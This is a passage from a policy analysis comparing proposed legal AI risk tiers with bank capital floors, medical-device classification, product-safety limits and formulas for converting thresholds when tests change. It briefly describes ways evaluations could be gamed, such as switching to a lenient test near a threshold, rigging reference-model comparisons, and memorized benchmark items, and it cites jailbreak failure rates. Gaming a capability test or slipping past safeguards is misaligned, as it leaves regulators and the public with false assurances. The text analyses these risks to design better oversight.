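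A lower estimate of risk lets a bank hold less capital, so a bank gains when its model is optimistic. In 2013 the Basel Committee published a study in which 32 large banks assessed many of the same borrowers. Their estimates differed so much that a bank reporting a capital ratio of 10% might have reported as little as 8% or as much as 12% if it had judged risk as the typical bank did. For most banks the ratio would have changed by no more than one percentage point, and the committee thought that much of the overall variation in risk weights reflected real differences between banks' assets. But at the extremes, two banks could hold very different amounts of capital against the same loans.

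A bank can get back under a risk limit by changing its risk model, as JPMorgan did in 2012. In January of that year, one of its trading units was exceeding a limit on how much it might lose in a day. The bank introduced a new model, which halved the estimated loss from $132 million to $66 million, according to a later US Senate investigation. The trades were no safer, and they eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. JPMorgan found errors in the new model and went back to the old one. An AI developer could similarly stay under a threshold by switching to a less sensitive test just as its AI model approached it.

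In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how much banks could reduce their capital requirements by using their own models. Under its output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. Suppose the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $60 billion. The bank must use $72.5 billion, so with a minimum capital requirement of 8% it needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.8 billion. That is still less than the $8 billion required under the standard formula alone. The EU is phasing the floor in, from 50% in 2025 to the full 72.5% in 2030.

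A regulator could adapt the output floor by setting a minimum tier, since it can't take 72.5% of a tier such as "High". For example, it could put every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation in at least the second-highest common tier, and let the developer's tests raise the model's tier but not lower it. This would limit the effect of a lenient test, but it would also burden harmless models, as the output floor burdens banks whose loans are safe.

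The comparison with banks fails mainly because AI developers have less evidence. A bank has years of records of which borrowers repaid, and its supervisor can check the bank's risk model against them before approving it. If the model proves too optimistic, the first signs are usually loan losses that the bank's capital can absorb. A developer has no such record of attacks that use frontier models, so a regulator would have to rely much more on the tests themselves.

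## How medical-device law sets and changes risk classes

Like AI developers, medical-device regulators often have to judge a product before anyone has much experience with it. American law has divided medical devices into three risk classes since 1976. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved many kinds of device between classes without needing Congress to rewrite the classes each time.

### The three American classes

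The FDA classifies types of device, not individual products. It has defined about 1,700 types, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. Each type's class depends on how much control the agency needs to be reasonably sure that the devices are safe and effective.

The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* describes the requirements for each class. Every manufacturer must follow the general controls, which include registering with the FDA, reporting injuries and running a quality system. These are enough for Class I. For Class II, the FDA adds special controls written for that type of device, such as a performance test or a warning on the label. A Class III device, such as an artificial heart valve, also needs premarket approval, which means the FDA examines the evidence for that product before anyone can sell it.

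A device can be dangerous and still be in Class II if known controls can manage the danger. A faulty infusion pump can kill a patient, but the FDA can specify tests and safeguards for pumps, so most are in Class II. In this respect the classes are more like Anthropic's ASL Standards, which are levels of safeguards, than like OpenAI's Critical level, which describes what a model can do.

A manufacturer first decides the device's intended use, meaning what it is for and who should use it. The FDA judges intended use mainly from the manufacturer's claims, including labels and advertisements. The manufacturer then takes one of four routes to market, which the FDA describes in *How to Study and Market Your Device*.

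| Route | Usual devices | What the manufacturer must show before selling |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Most Class I types and some Class II types, such as elastic bandages (Class I) | Nothing, if the device stays within the limits of the exemption |
| 510(k) notification | Most Class II types | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale |
| De Novo request | New types of low or moderate risk | General controls, with special controls if necessary, make the device reasonably safe and effective |
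| Premarket approval | Class III types | Valid scientific evidence that this particular device is reasonably safe and effective |

By June 2026 the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most were in Class II and reached the market through the 510(k) pathway.

If a device matches no existing type, it automatically goes into Class III, and nobody has to show that it is dangerous. The manufacturer can then seek premarket approval or file a De Novo request for a lower class. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type and publishes the controls. Other manufacturers can then use the first device as their comparison for a 510(k), according to FDA training slides. This default resembles the "cannot rule out" rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, because both impose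 the stricter treatment until somebody produces evidence for a lighter one.

Manufacturers choose what to claim for a device, but they don't choose which regulation applies to those claims. In 2018 someone asked the FDA about three kinds of radiology software: one that marks suspicious areas on an image, one that calculates a patient's risk of disease, and one that moves urgent cases up the radiologist's list. The FDA replied in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) that the first was an image analyzer, the second was probably diagnostic software, and the third was probably triage software. Each type has its own regulation. The same neural network could power all three, but a company that sold it for all three purposes would have to satisfy three sets of controls.

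### Moving image analyzers from Class III to Class II

On June 26, 1998, the FDA approved the M1000 ImageChecker, a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. It was a new type of device, so it was in Class III. By 2018 the FDA had approved 11 such devices, for mammograms, breast ultrasound, and chest and dental X-rays.

The agency took years to decide that Class III was too strict. In March 2008 and November 2009, it asked panels of outside experts how manufacturers should test the software, and in July 2012 it published guidance on testing. In April 2015 it announced that it was considering a lower class, and nobody objected. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers*, a proposed order published on June 4, 2018, gave the public two months to comment. The final order appeared on January 22, 2020, and took effect on February 21.

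The change took nearly five years from the first announcement and about 20 months from the proposed order. A company that finished a mammography program in 2016 needed premarket approval, even though the FDA already suspected this was unnecessary.

To lower the device's class, the FDA had to find that general and special controls would be enough. It could rely only on valid scientific evidence that was publicly available, which excluded trade secrets and the contents of pending applications. Under such a rule, the confidential internal measures that Anthropic uses to judge whether its models speed up research couldn't justify moving a model to a lower tier.

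The FDA relied partly on the devices' safety record. In the previous ten years, it had received no reports of injuries or malfunctions involving the software, and there had been only one recall, of a device that a company had sold without approval. Similar software for detecting lung nodules on CT scans was already in Class II and had never been recalled, while software for detecting them on ordinary X-rays was in Class III.

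This record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the software fails to mark a tumor and the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may never find out, and is unlikely to report a faulty device if it does. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues compared digital mammograms from more than 300,000 women and found that radiologists were no more accurate with this kind of software than without it. In Class II, manufacturers must still test each new program by methods they specify beforehand and show that it improves the performance of the people reading the images.

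The proposed order received only two comments. One commenter asked the FDA to require data on how the devices performed after sale, regular retraining for doctors, and a set process for quality checks. The FDA rejected all three requests in writing and gave its reasons. One was that nothing in nearly 20 years of experience had suggested such data was necessary. California's SB 53 also requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but they don't have to invite or answer objections.

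In 2012, Congress simplified the process for changing the risk class of device types that were on the market before 1976. The FDA no longer needs a full rulemaking, but it must still publish a proposed order, consider comments and hold an expert panel meeting, according to its *Medical Device Classification Procedures* (2018).

### Moving a device up a class

Slow reclassification wastes money when a device's class is too high and can lead to injuries when it is too low. In 2002 the FDA cleared a surgical mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina, using the 510(k) process because the mesh was similar to older mesh for other operations, such as hernia repair. The agency warned doctors about complications in October 2008 and said in July 2011 that serious ones were "not rare". It proposed moving the mesh from Class II to Class III in 2014, completed the move in January 2016,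 and gave manufacturers 30 months to apply for approval. In April 2019 it ordered the last products for this use off the American market, more than ten years after its first warning.

AI tiers would probably need to move upward more often than downward because models keep gaining abilities, so the mesh case is the more relevant precedent. If a regulator took ten years to respond to a dangerous capability, the model that prompted the response would have gone out of use years earlier.

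The FDA can act quickly without changing a device's class. It can order a recall if a device would probably cause serious injury or death. An AI law could likewise let a regulator restrict one model in an emergency without first going through the slow process of revising a tier.

### A request to let manufacturers judge the risk

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology software, asked the FDA to exempt image analyzers and three related device types from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Manufacturers would have assessed each new product's risk themselves and chosen a monitoring plan to match. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the FDA published the petition on December 29, received more than 45 comments and refused the request on April 1, 2026. The law treats such a petition as granted if the FDA doesn't respond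 within 180 days.

According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency objected that the petition gave it no way to check the manufacturers' plans, and that clearance for one product doesn't show that a company will develop the next one competently. The FDA had looked at every application it eventually cleared over several years for one type of radiology AI software, and found that it had put all of them on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of these applications came from companies that already had an authorized product of that type.

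AI developers now have roughly the arrangement that the FDA refused. The FDA's experience suggests that competent companies often make mistakes in their testing, and that reviewers can catch them. But FDA reviewers had hundreds of similar products to learn from. The agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 alone.

### Dated standards and periods of overlap

The FDA also separates a device's class from the technical standards that manufacturers use to test it. Since 1997 the law has allowed the agency to recognize standards written by outside bodies. A manufacturer that declares that its device meets a recognized standard has less to prove about its methods. Recognized standards are voluntary, and a manufacturer can use another method if it can justify the choice.

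The FDA recognizes one dated edition of a standard at a time. For example, the International Organization for Standardization published a new edition of ISO 14971, its standard for managing the risks of medical devices, in December 2019. The FDA recognized it that month but accepted declarations based on the 2007 edition until December 2022, so that companies could finish projects they had begun under the old edition. This is a static reference that an agency updates.

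If a regulator allowed an overlap between the old and new versions of an AI test, it would need an extra rule. When Anthropic rebuilt its virology test, one model's score fell slightly and another's rose. If the cut-off lay between each model's old and new scores, a developer that could choose the version for each model could keep both below it. The regulator could prevent this by requiring both versions during the overlap and counting the higher score.

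### Europe's Rule 11

The EU has four device classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers determine the class themselves by applying written rules to the device's intended purpose. They can usually sell a Class I device on the basis of their own declaration. For the other classes, they need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has approved to check devices.

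Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software. A program that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body's processes is Class IIa or IIb. All other software is Class I.

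Under the previous law, manufacturers could put much of their software in Class I. Rule 11 moved most of it to higher classes, although the products hadn't become more dangerous. The law firm Gleiss Lutz concludes that virtually no medical software is still in Class I. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) adds that the rule affected even most apps that patients use to manage their own conditions.

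One problem is that Rule 11 considers how bad an outcome could be but not how likely it is. On a literal reading, an app that tells people whether a mole needs a doctor's attention could fall in Class III even if it missed only one melanoma in a million uses, because somebody could die from that miss. Google DeepMind's phrase "at severe scale" has a similar ambiguity.

The higher classes also required more notified bodies than the EU had. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes several deadline extensions to this shortage. Legislators adopted the regulation in 2017 to apply from May 2020, but postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. Software that moved up from Class I had until May 2024 to comply, and a 2023 amendment extended this to the end of 2028, more than 11 years after the regulation was adopted.

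Manufacturers can use the grace period only if they don't significantly change the product's design or purpose. An app that stays much the same for years can meet that condition, but AI developers retrain and replace their models so often that a similar grace period would be of little use to them.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, says an evaluation found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The proposal would revise Rule 11 to match software's class more closely to its clinical risk, using categories that an international group of regulators set out as a grid. A Commission official said it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory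 professionals.

Lawyers disagree about how much the proposal would change. Baker McKenzie expects lower classes for some software, which would then no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and expects almost all medical software to stay in Class IIa or above. If specialists can't agree on which products a new sentence would reclassify, a legislature should probably test the wording of an AI tier on real models before enacting it.

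### Approving changes in advance

Regulators normally assess a device at one point in time and expect it to stay much the same. A manufacturer that makes an important change usually has to file a new 510(k) or a supplement to its approval. This is awkward for AI software because its makers can improve it every few months by training it on more data.

Under the FDA's system of predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and accepted its first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress explicitly authorized the plans in 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for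 a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

Suppose a program finds 90% of the cancers in a set of test images and raises false alarms on 10% of the healthy ones. Its maker wants to retrain it on images from two new brands of scanner. The plan could allow this if the new version, tested on 2,000 images the developers have never seen, finds at least 90% of the cancers and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of the healthy images. A version that scores 92% and 9% could be released immediately, but one that scores 95% and 14% could not, even though it finds more cancers. The maker would need a new application to have the program recommend a diagnosis as well, because that would be a different use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*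 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios for deciding which changes a plan covers.

Few companies use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the three parts above and a way of notifying users. The researchers couldn't say why so few companies use the plans. One possible reason is that, before selling the first version, a company has to know what it will want to change.

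AI developers would have more trouble with that requirement. A developer could write a plan for giving an existing model a new tool or more time to reason, and the plan could set a maximum score on a set of biology tests. It could hardly write one for its next model, because nobody can predict which abilities will emerge in training. Such a plan would also cover only the developer's own changes, but outsiders can raise a model's performance with better scaffolds.

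The idea might work better for the tests than for the models. A regulator could publish a plan for when it will replace a saturated test, how it will compare the old and new versions, and who will approve the new cut-off. Developers would know the procedure in advance, but not the test questions.

### The FDA and generative AI

As of June 2026, the FDA had apparently not authorized any device that uses generative AI, which produces text or images. In August it published a discussion paper on how it might assess such devices. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal, and that it doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

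The paper estimates risk from how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. A program that gives a doctor background information about a rash would rank low, and one that adjusts a patient's insulin without supervision would rank high. Covington points out that the paper doesn't explain how these rankings relate to Classes I, II and III.

The FDA would assess the finished device that doctors or patients use, not the general-purpose model inside it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, test results for the underlying model are unlikely to be enough, because the prompts, filters and user interface also affect how the device performs. The device would first undergo standard tests, and its maker would then confirm the results in realistic clinical conditions. This is a sensible way to assess a medical product, but it doesn't address the problem that developers'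 tiers are meant to solve, which is deciding how to protect the underlying model before anyone knows which products will use it.

Even with a finished device, the FDA would have to work out what counts as a pass. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) objects that manufacturers normally derive pass marks from a device's design requirements, and that the paper doesn't explain how to write those requirements for software whose answers vary. MedTech Dive adds that open-ended questions make it harder to know where a device's intended use ends.

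The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The trade can make sense when a device's mistakes harm one patient at a time, because early reports can lead to a correction before many people are hurt. It makes much less sense for an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because an epidemic might be the first sign of a problem.

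### Comparing device classes with AI tiers

| | American medical devices | Developers' AI tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the class or tier | Intended use, and the controls needed to make it safe | What the model can do, including for people who misuse it |
| Main evidence | Performance tests and clinical studies of the stated use | Capability tests, expert exercises and a few trials with people |
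| Who writes the classes or tiers | Congress | The developer |
| Who places a product | The FDA, after the manufacturer chooses its claims | The developer |
| Time to change a line | Usually years, with public comment | Weeks or months, at the developer's discretion |
| Changes to the product | A new application, or a plan that the FDA has accepted | The developer decides whether to test again |

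Intended use is the hardest feature of device law to carry over to AI safety tiers. A radiology company can keep its product in a simpler category by promising that the software only marks images, and doctors have good reasons to respect that limit. OpenAI could state that Astra isn't intended for breaking into power stations, but the people its safeguards are meant to stop would ignore the statement. Device regulators do address misuse, but they assume that users want the right result. When the FDA reclassified image analyzers, it considered the risk that hospitals would use them on the wrong patients and required clearer labels.

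The quality of the evidence also depends on the device having a narrow use. Researchers can show radiologists hundreds of old mammograms, with and without the software, and check their answers against what later happened to the patients. AI developers have no such record of outcomes for weapons, so they have to use harmless substitute tasks in their trials.

The 510(k) route would also be risky for frontier AI models. It relies on a new device being much like an old one, but developers build each new model to be more capable than the last. If a regulator let each model inherit the tier of a similar predecessor, it could miss a gradual increase in danger, so it would need a fixed baseline like the ones developers use.

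Other features of medical-device law don't depend on a product having a narrow use. An AI regulator could assign the tiers itself, publish proposed changes, answer objections in writing, and recognize dated versions of tests. If it adopted the FDA's rule on public evidence, it might need an exception, because publishing the details of a weapons test could help an attacker. It could show those details to independent experts instead.

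An AI law could also treat the tier and the decision about each model separately, as the FDA does with devices. The FDA takes years to change the class of a device type, but its target for deciding an ordinary 510(k) submission is 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer spends answering questions. Even 90 days may be too slow for AI, since OpenAI went from first doubts about Astra to a formal finding in 25 days.

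One way to deal with the delay would be to copy the automatic Class III default. A new frontier model would start in a high tier and move down only when the regulator was satisfied. Safeguards would then be in place throughout the review, though a slow decision would cost the developer money. This would be reasonable if the high tier required stronger security and filters. But if it required a halt to development, developers would have to test each new model before they were allowed to finish it.

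## How product-safety law handles fixed limits and revised tests

Many product-safety limits are plain numbers, whereas medical-device classes depend largely on regulators' judgement. In the United States, any part of a children's product that a child can reach may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead by weight. A 20-gram plastic wheel may therefore contain up to 2 milligrams.

### The limit on lead in children's products

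Congress set the lead limit in 2008 and lowered it in steps, which gave manufacturers time to change their materials. The limit started at 600 ppm in February 2009, fell to 300 ppm that August and reached 100 ppm in August 2011. Under the U.S. Code, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which enforces the limit, could have kept a higher one for any type of product that manufacturers couldn't feasibly make with so little lead.

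The limit works as a fixed line partly because lead is an element. A wheel contains a definite amount of lead whether or not anyone measures it. A laboratory can dissolve a piece of the wheel in acid and measure the lead in the solution, and a second laboratory should get nearly the same answer. The CPSC requires manufacturers to use an outside laboratory that it has accepted. Some materials, such as certain untreated wood products, don't need testing, but the limit still applies to them.

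Doctors also know that lead can damage a child's brain, impair hearing and make learning harder, and that high levels can kill. A blood test shows how much lead a child has absorbed. Under Congress's rule on exceptions, a manufacturer that can't avoid using lead in a part must show, among other things, that the part will cause no measurable increase in a child's blood lead. AI developers have no similar way to measure how much danger a model has added.

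Congress set the lead limit at 100 ppm, a level it expected most manufacturers to be able to meet. Doctors haven't found a safe level of lead, so the limit doesn't mark the point where lead becomes dangerous. Congress also told the CPSC to review the limit at least every five years and lower it as far as is technologically feasible. A lower limit can count as feasible if a product that meets it is already on sale, but the limit is still 100 ppm.

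An AI law could set safeguards in the same way, by requiring security as strong as the best that any developer already uses for a similar model. It would still need a trigger that determines which models the duty covers. Developers might also be slower to improve their security if each improvement became a legal duty.

The law on lead also covers new ways of measuring it. For paint, which has a separate limit of 90 ppm, the CPSC may use X-ray fluorescence, in which an instrument shines X-rays on the surface and identifies the metals from the radiation they give off. Under the statute, a new method doesn't change the limit. The limit can stay the same because the old and new methods both measure the amount of lead, and if they disagree, technicians can check them against a sample with a known lead content. Nobody can make a reference sample like that for hacking, so when two tests of an AI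 model's hacking ability disagree, it is much harder to tell which is right.

### Keeping a standard up to date

A single numerical limit can't cover all the ways a toy might choke, cut or strangle a child, so in 2008 Congress made an existing toy standard, ASTM F963, mandatory. ASTM International is a private organization whose committees write technical standards. Its toy committee includes manufacturers and consumer advocates.

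Under the U.S. Code's *Mandatory toy safety standards* section, ASTM notifies the CPSC when it revises its toy standard. The new version becomes mandatory 180 days later unless the CPSC decides within the first 90 days that the revision doesn't improve safety. In that case, the old version stays in force.

ASTM has revised F963 five times since 2009, according to the CPSC's *Safety Standard for Toys* (2025). It approved the latest version on August 1, 2023. The CPSC adopted that version in January 2024 through *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024), a direct final rule that took effect in April, less than nine months after ASTM's approval. An agency uses a direct final rule to skip the usual proposal when it expects no serious objection. The CPSC (2026) issued another in May 2026 for toddler beds. The new standard was to apply from August 29 unless someone filed a significant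 adverse comment by June 15.

This is a dynamic reference with a regulator's veto, so it is less open to the constitutional objections described earlier. But the timetable suits toys better than AI. Anthropic revised its policy so often in 2026 that, under it, the year's fifth version would have appeared before the first took effect. The regulator would also have had to decide whether each version improved safety. That would have been hard in May 2026, when Anthropic made one part of its threshold for new weapons easier to meet and another part harder.

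The EU gives manufacturers more choice. Its product laws state essential requirements in general terms, such as that a toy must not endanger a child's health, and European standards bodies write the technical details. Once the European Commission cites one of these harmonised standards in the *Official Journal*, products that meet it get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume they satisfy the legal requirements it covers. A toymaker can ignore the standard, but it must then have a notified body examine the toy.

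A new edition of a standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. The Commission often keeps the old edition on its list for a transition period, commonly about 18 months, during which manufacturers can use either edition. It can also deny the presumption to one part of a standard. In 2015 it did this to a section on driver visibility in a standard for hydraulic excavators, while leaving the rest of the standard on the list.

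The AI Act uses the same arrangement for models with systemic risk. Providers can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, and following the standard then creates the presumption. That standard could contain common tiers and tests. Keeping the tests secret would be difficult, though, because in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required access to four harmonised standards, three of them about toys. If an AI standard contained the questions from a weapons test, publishing it could help attackers and let developers train their models on the answers.

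IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets the performance a system must achieve and leaves engineers free to change the technology. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of failure rates. Regulators often treat the standard as good practice, although it isn't a law.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent or constant use |
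|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once every ten years, and regulators will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years. The emergency shutdown may then fail at most once in 2,000 times it is needed (20,000 ÷ 10), which requires SIL 3. If engineers later replace the sensors, the required level stays the same, and they only have to show that the new system still meets it.

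A law could define levels of AI safeguards in a similar way. For example, Astra's refusals failed 8.5% of the time in OpenAI's tests of attempted misuse, which is numerically within the range for SIL 1. OpenAI also has other safeguards, so the whole system may fail less often.

But a valve usually fails because of wear or a random fault, while an attacker who finds a working trick can use it thousands of times. Ordinary software has a similar problem, because a bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies on design and testing methods that get stricter at each level, rather than on a measured failure rate. A law on AI safeguards would probably have to do something similar.

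### When a new test changes the reading

A refrigerator contains a fixed amount of lead, but its measured electricity use depends on how testers run it. If a new test requires them to open the door more often, the same refrigerator will use more electricity and may exceed the legal limit.

The *Test procedures* section of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Energy to review each appliance test at least every seven years and to give the public at least 60 days to comment on a proposed change. During that process, the Secretary must determine whether the new test would alter the measured results. If it would, the Secretary must also change the limit appliances must meet. The department runs the new test on a representative sample of products that only just meet the old limit, and their average result becomes the new limit.

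Suppose the limit for a type of refrigerator is 400 kilowatt-hours a year. Three models each use exactly 400 in the old test, but 430, 440 and 450 in the new one, so the new limit is 440. The third model now exceeds the limit, but the law treats it as compliant because it met the old limit.

The principle can be written as a formula:

**new limit = old limit × (new reading ÷ old reading)**

For the refrigerators, this gives 400 × (440 ÷ 400) = 440. The limit is 10% higher but about as hard to meet as before.

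The EU did much the same for cars. Its target for the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars was 95 grams per kilometer, measured with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a laboratory test with gentle acceleration. In 2021 it switched to the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is longer and faster, so cars generally emit more in it. The European Environment Agency gives the WLTP equivalent of 95 grams as about 115.1 grams, 21% more. If the EU had kept the target at 95 grams, manufacturers would have had to cut emissions by another 17% just because the test had changed.

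The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) makes this conversion separately for each manufacturer, using the average emissions of its 2020 cars in both tests. If a manufacturer had a target of 95 grams and its cars averaged 100 in the old test and 120 in the new one, its new target would be 95 × (120 ÷ 100) = 114 grams, before adjustments for the weight of its cars.

This gave manufacturers a reason to report high results in the new test, which they could do by declaring values above those they had measured. If this manufacturer declared 126 grams instead of 120, its target would rise to 119.7 grams. The fine is €95 for each gram over the target, multiplied by the number of cars sold, so the extra 5.7 grams could save it about €540 per car.

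For the targets that began in 2025, the EU based the conversion on the ratio of measured WLTP emissions to declared NEDC emissions, according to *CO2 emission standards for new passenger cars and vans* (2023) by the ICCT, a clean-transport research group. The European Commission gives the resulting target as 93.6 grams, a 15% cut, so the starting point must have been about 110.1 grams, or 5 grams less than the earlier figure. Other differences between the two calculations may explain part of the gap.

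The formula also requires usable readings from both tests, which some manufacturers didn't have. A company that sold no cars in the EU in 2020 gets the average of the other manufacturers' converted targets, weighted by how many cars each sold. For a company that sold only electric cars, both readings are zero and the formula would divide zero by zero, so the regulation gives it the old target.

### Converting a capability threshold

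A regulator could use the same formula for an AI capability test if it kept a set of reference models. Suppose a model enters the top tier when it solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The tasks have leaked onto the internet, so the regulator writes new ones and runs both sets on four models that were not trained on either.

| Reference model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 51% |
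| B | 48% | 57% |
| C | 52% | 63% |
| D | 58% | 69% |
| Average | 50% | 60% |

The new cut-off is 50 × (60 ÷ 50) = 60%. Models C and D are in the top tier under both tests, and A and B are below it under both. If the regulator had kept the cut-off at 50%, all four would have been in the top tier, even though the only change was that the tasks got easier.

Multiplying the old cut-off by a ratio of reference models' scores works best when the new test measures the same skill in the same way and those models score close to the cut-off. A ratio of 1.2 from models scoring near 50% may be wrong for a cut-off far from 50%. Applied to a cut-off of 85%, it gives 102%, which no model can score. The American appliance rule avoids this problem by testing only products that are right at the limit.

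A regulator without any models near 85% could convert the odds of success instead. The reference models' odds rose by half, from 1:1 (50%) to 1.5:1 (60%). With the same increase, odds of 5.67:1 (85%) would become 8.5:1, or about 89%. This assumes the new tasks are easier by the same amount for stronger models, which the regulator would want to check.

Reference models can also give a misleading ratio if they have memorized part of the old test. Based only on Astra's scores on the two versions of ExploitBench, 100% and 39%, the formula would convert a 50% cut-off to 19.5%. If the original score came partly from memorized flaws, 19.5% is too low. A model that had memorized nothing and scored 30% on both versions would move into the top tier without being any more capable.

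A developer that ran the comparison itself would have much the same incentive as the carmakers. If it tested the reference models with poor tools on the old tasks and good tools on the new ones, the ratio would rise, and so would the cut-off for its next model. The regulator could prevent this by running both tests itself with the same tools. It would need access to the reference models for as long as it used them, including any that developers had withdrawn from sale.

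Even an honest conversion of a limit to a revised test keeps only the average difficulty the same, so some models near the limit could still move from one side of it to the other, as they could have on Anthropic's rebuilt virology test. American appliance law protects products in this position by treating them as compliant if they met the old limit. That does little harm when the product is a refrigerator that uses slightly too much electricity, but it would be a poor rule for a model that a better test had shown to be dangerous.

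### When conversion would preserve a mistake

The formula assumes that the old limit was in the right place. It wasn't when the CPSC regulated water beads, small polymer balls that swell when soaked. Young children sometimes swallow the beads, and one that is 7 millimeters wide can grow to 50 millimeters.

Under ASTM F963, testers soaked a water bead for up to three days and then pushed it through a 20-millimeter hole with a rod. ASTM had based the size of the hole on the outlet of an 18-month-old's stomach. But beads that passed this test still hurt children. The CPSC estimated that American emergency rooms treated 6,300 injuries related to water beads from 2017 to 2022.

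The test turned out to have two flaws. Beads usually leave the stomach before they have fully swollen and then get stuck further along, often at the valve between the small and large intestines. The rod also tended to break the beads, which counted as a pass, but the beads children swallowed stayed whole.

If the CPSC had followed the appliance rule, it would have taken beads that barely passed the old test and measured them with a better one. Suppose those beads were 24 millimeters wide uncrushed. The converted limit would have been 24 millimeters, and the same beads would have stayed on sale.

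The CPSC based its new limit on injuries instead. It couldn't find reliable figures for the size of the valve in children under three, so it looked at which beads had caused blockages. ASTM had drafted a limit of 12 millimeters, based on one case in which a bead of about 13 millimeters got stuck in a 13-month-old girl. The CPSC objected that this case showed that 13 millimeters was dangerous but not how small a bead had to be to pass safely. The CPSC first proposed 9 millimeters, but the final limit is 5, according to its *Water Bead Toys Business Guidance*. The rule took effect in March 2026, 18 months after the proposal.

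An AI regulator would face the same choice if a new test revealed a dangerous ability that the old one had missed. It would have less evidence than the CPSC, which had records of hundreds of injuries, and waiting for similar records of AI-assisted attacks would defeat the purpose of the tier. Demonstrations outside the test, such as Astra's attack on a hardened browser, could partly substitute for those records.

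Scores will often rise both because the new test's tasks are easier and because the test reveals more of the models' ability. Suppose the new hacking test has somewhat easier tasks and gives models better tools, which attackers can also get. Human experts, who already had good tools, improve from 70% to 77%, a factor of 1.1. The reference models improve from 50% to 60%, a factor of 1.2. The regulator could use the experts' scores in the formula, which gives a cut-off of 50 × 1.1 = 55%. This corrects for the easier tasks but not for the ability that the better tools revealed.

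| Reference model | New score | Cut-off stays at 50% | Cut-off based on experts, 55% | Cut-off based on models, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | Top tier | Below | Below |
| B | 57% | Top tier | Top tier | Below |
| C | 63% | Top tier | Top tier | Top tier |
| D | 69% | Top tier | Top tier | Top tier |

The expert-based cut-off moves only model B up a tier. It relies on the new tasks being easier for people and models to the same extent, which may not be true. Clearer written instructions, for instance, might help a model a lot and an expert hardly at all. So the calculation is better as a starting point for the regulator's decision than as an automatic rule.

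A law could also say which cut-off applies while the regulator is still deciding. One cautious option is to use the lower of the old cut-off and the converted one. The cut-off would then fall if the new tasks are harder, as they may have been on the rebuilt ExploitBench, so a model couldn't leave the top tier just because the test changed. If the new tasks might be easier, the cut-off would stay at 50% until somebody showed that they were. But this rule would flag some harmless models.

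Finally, legislators have to decide whether a new limit applies to products already on the market. Congress applied the 600 and 300 ppm lead limits to everything on sale, including old stock, but applied the 100 ppm limit only to products made after it took effect. AI developers have less need than toymakers for an exemption for older products, because they can usually add safeguards to a released model if it runs on their own computers. But if a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, even if the model is later placed in a higher tier.

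## Arguments for and against fixing tiers in law

Device and product regulators can change classes, limits and tests without a new statute each time, so a legal AI tier wouldn't have to stay as first written. That removes one objection to putting tiers in law, but it doesn't show that the law should use a company's own tier. The argument for using one has four premises, all at least partly true.

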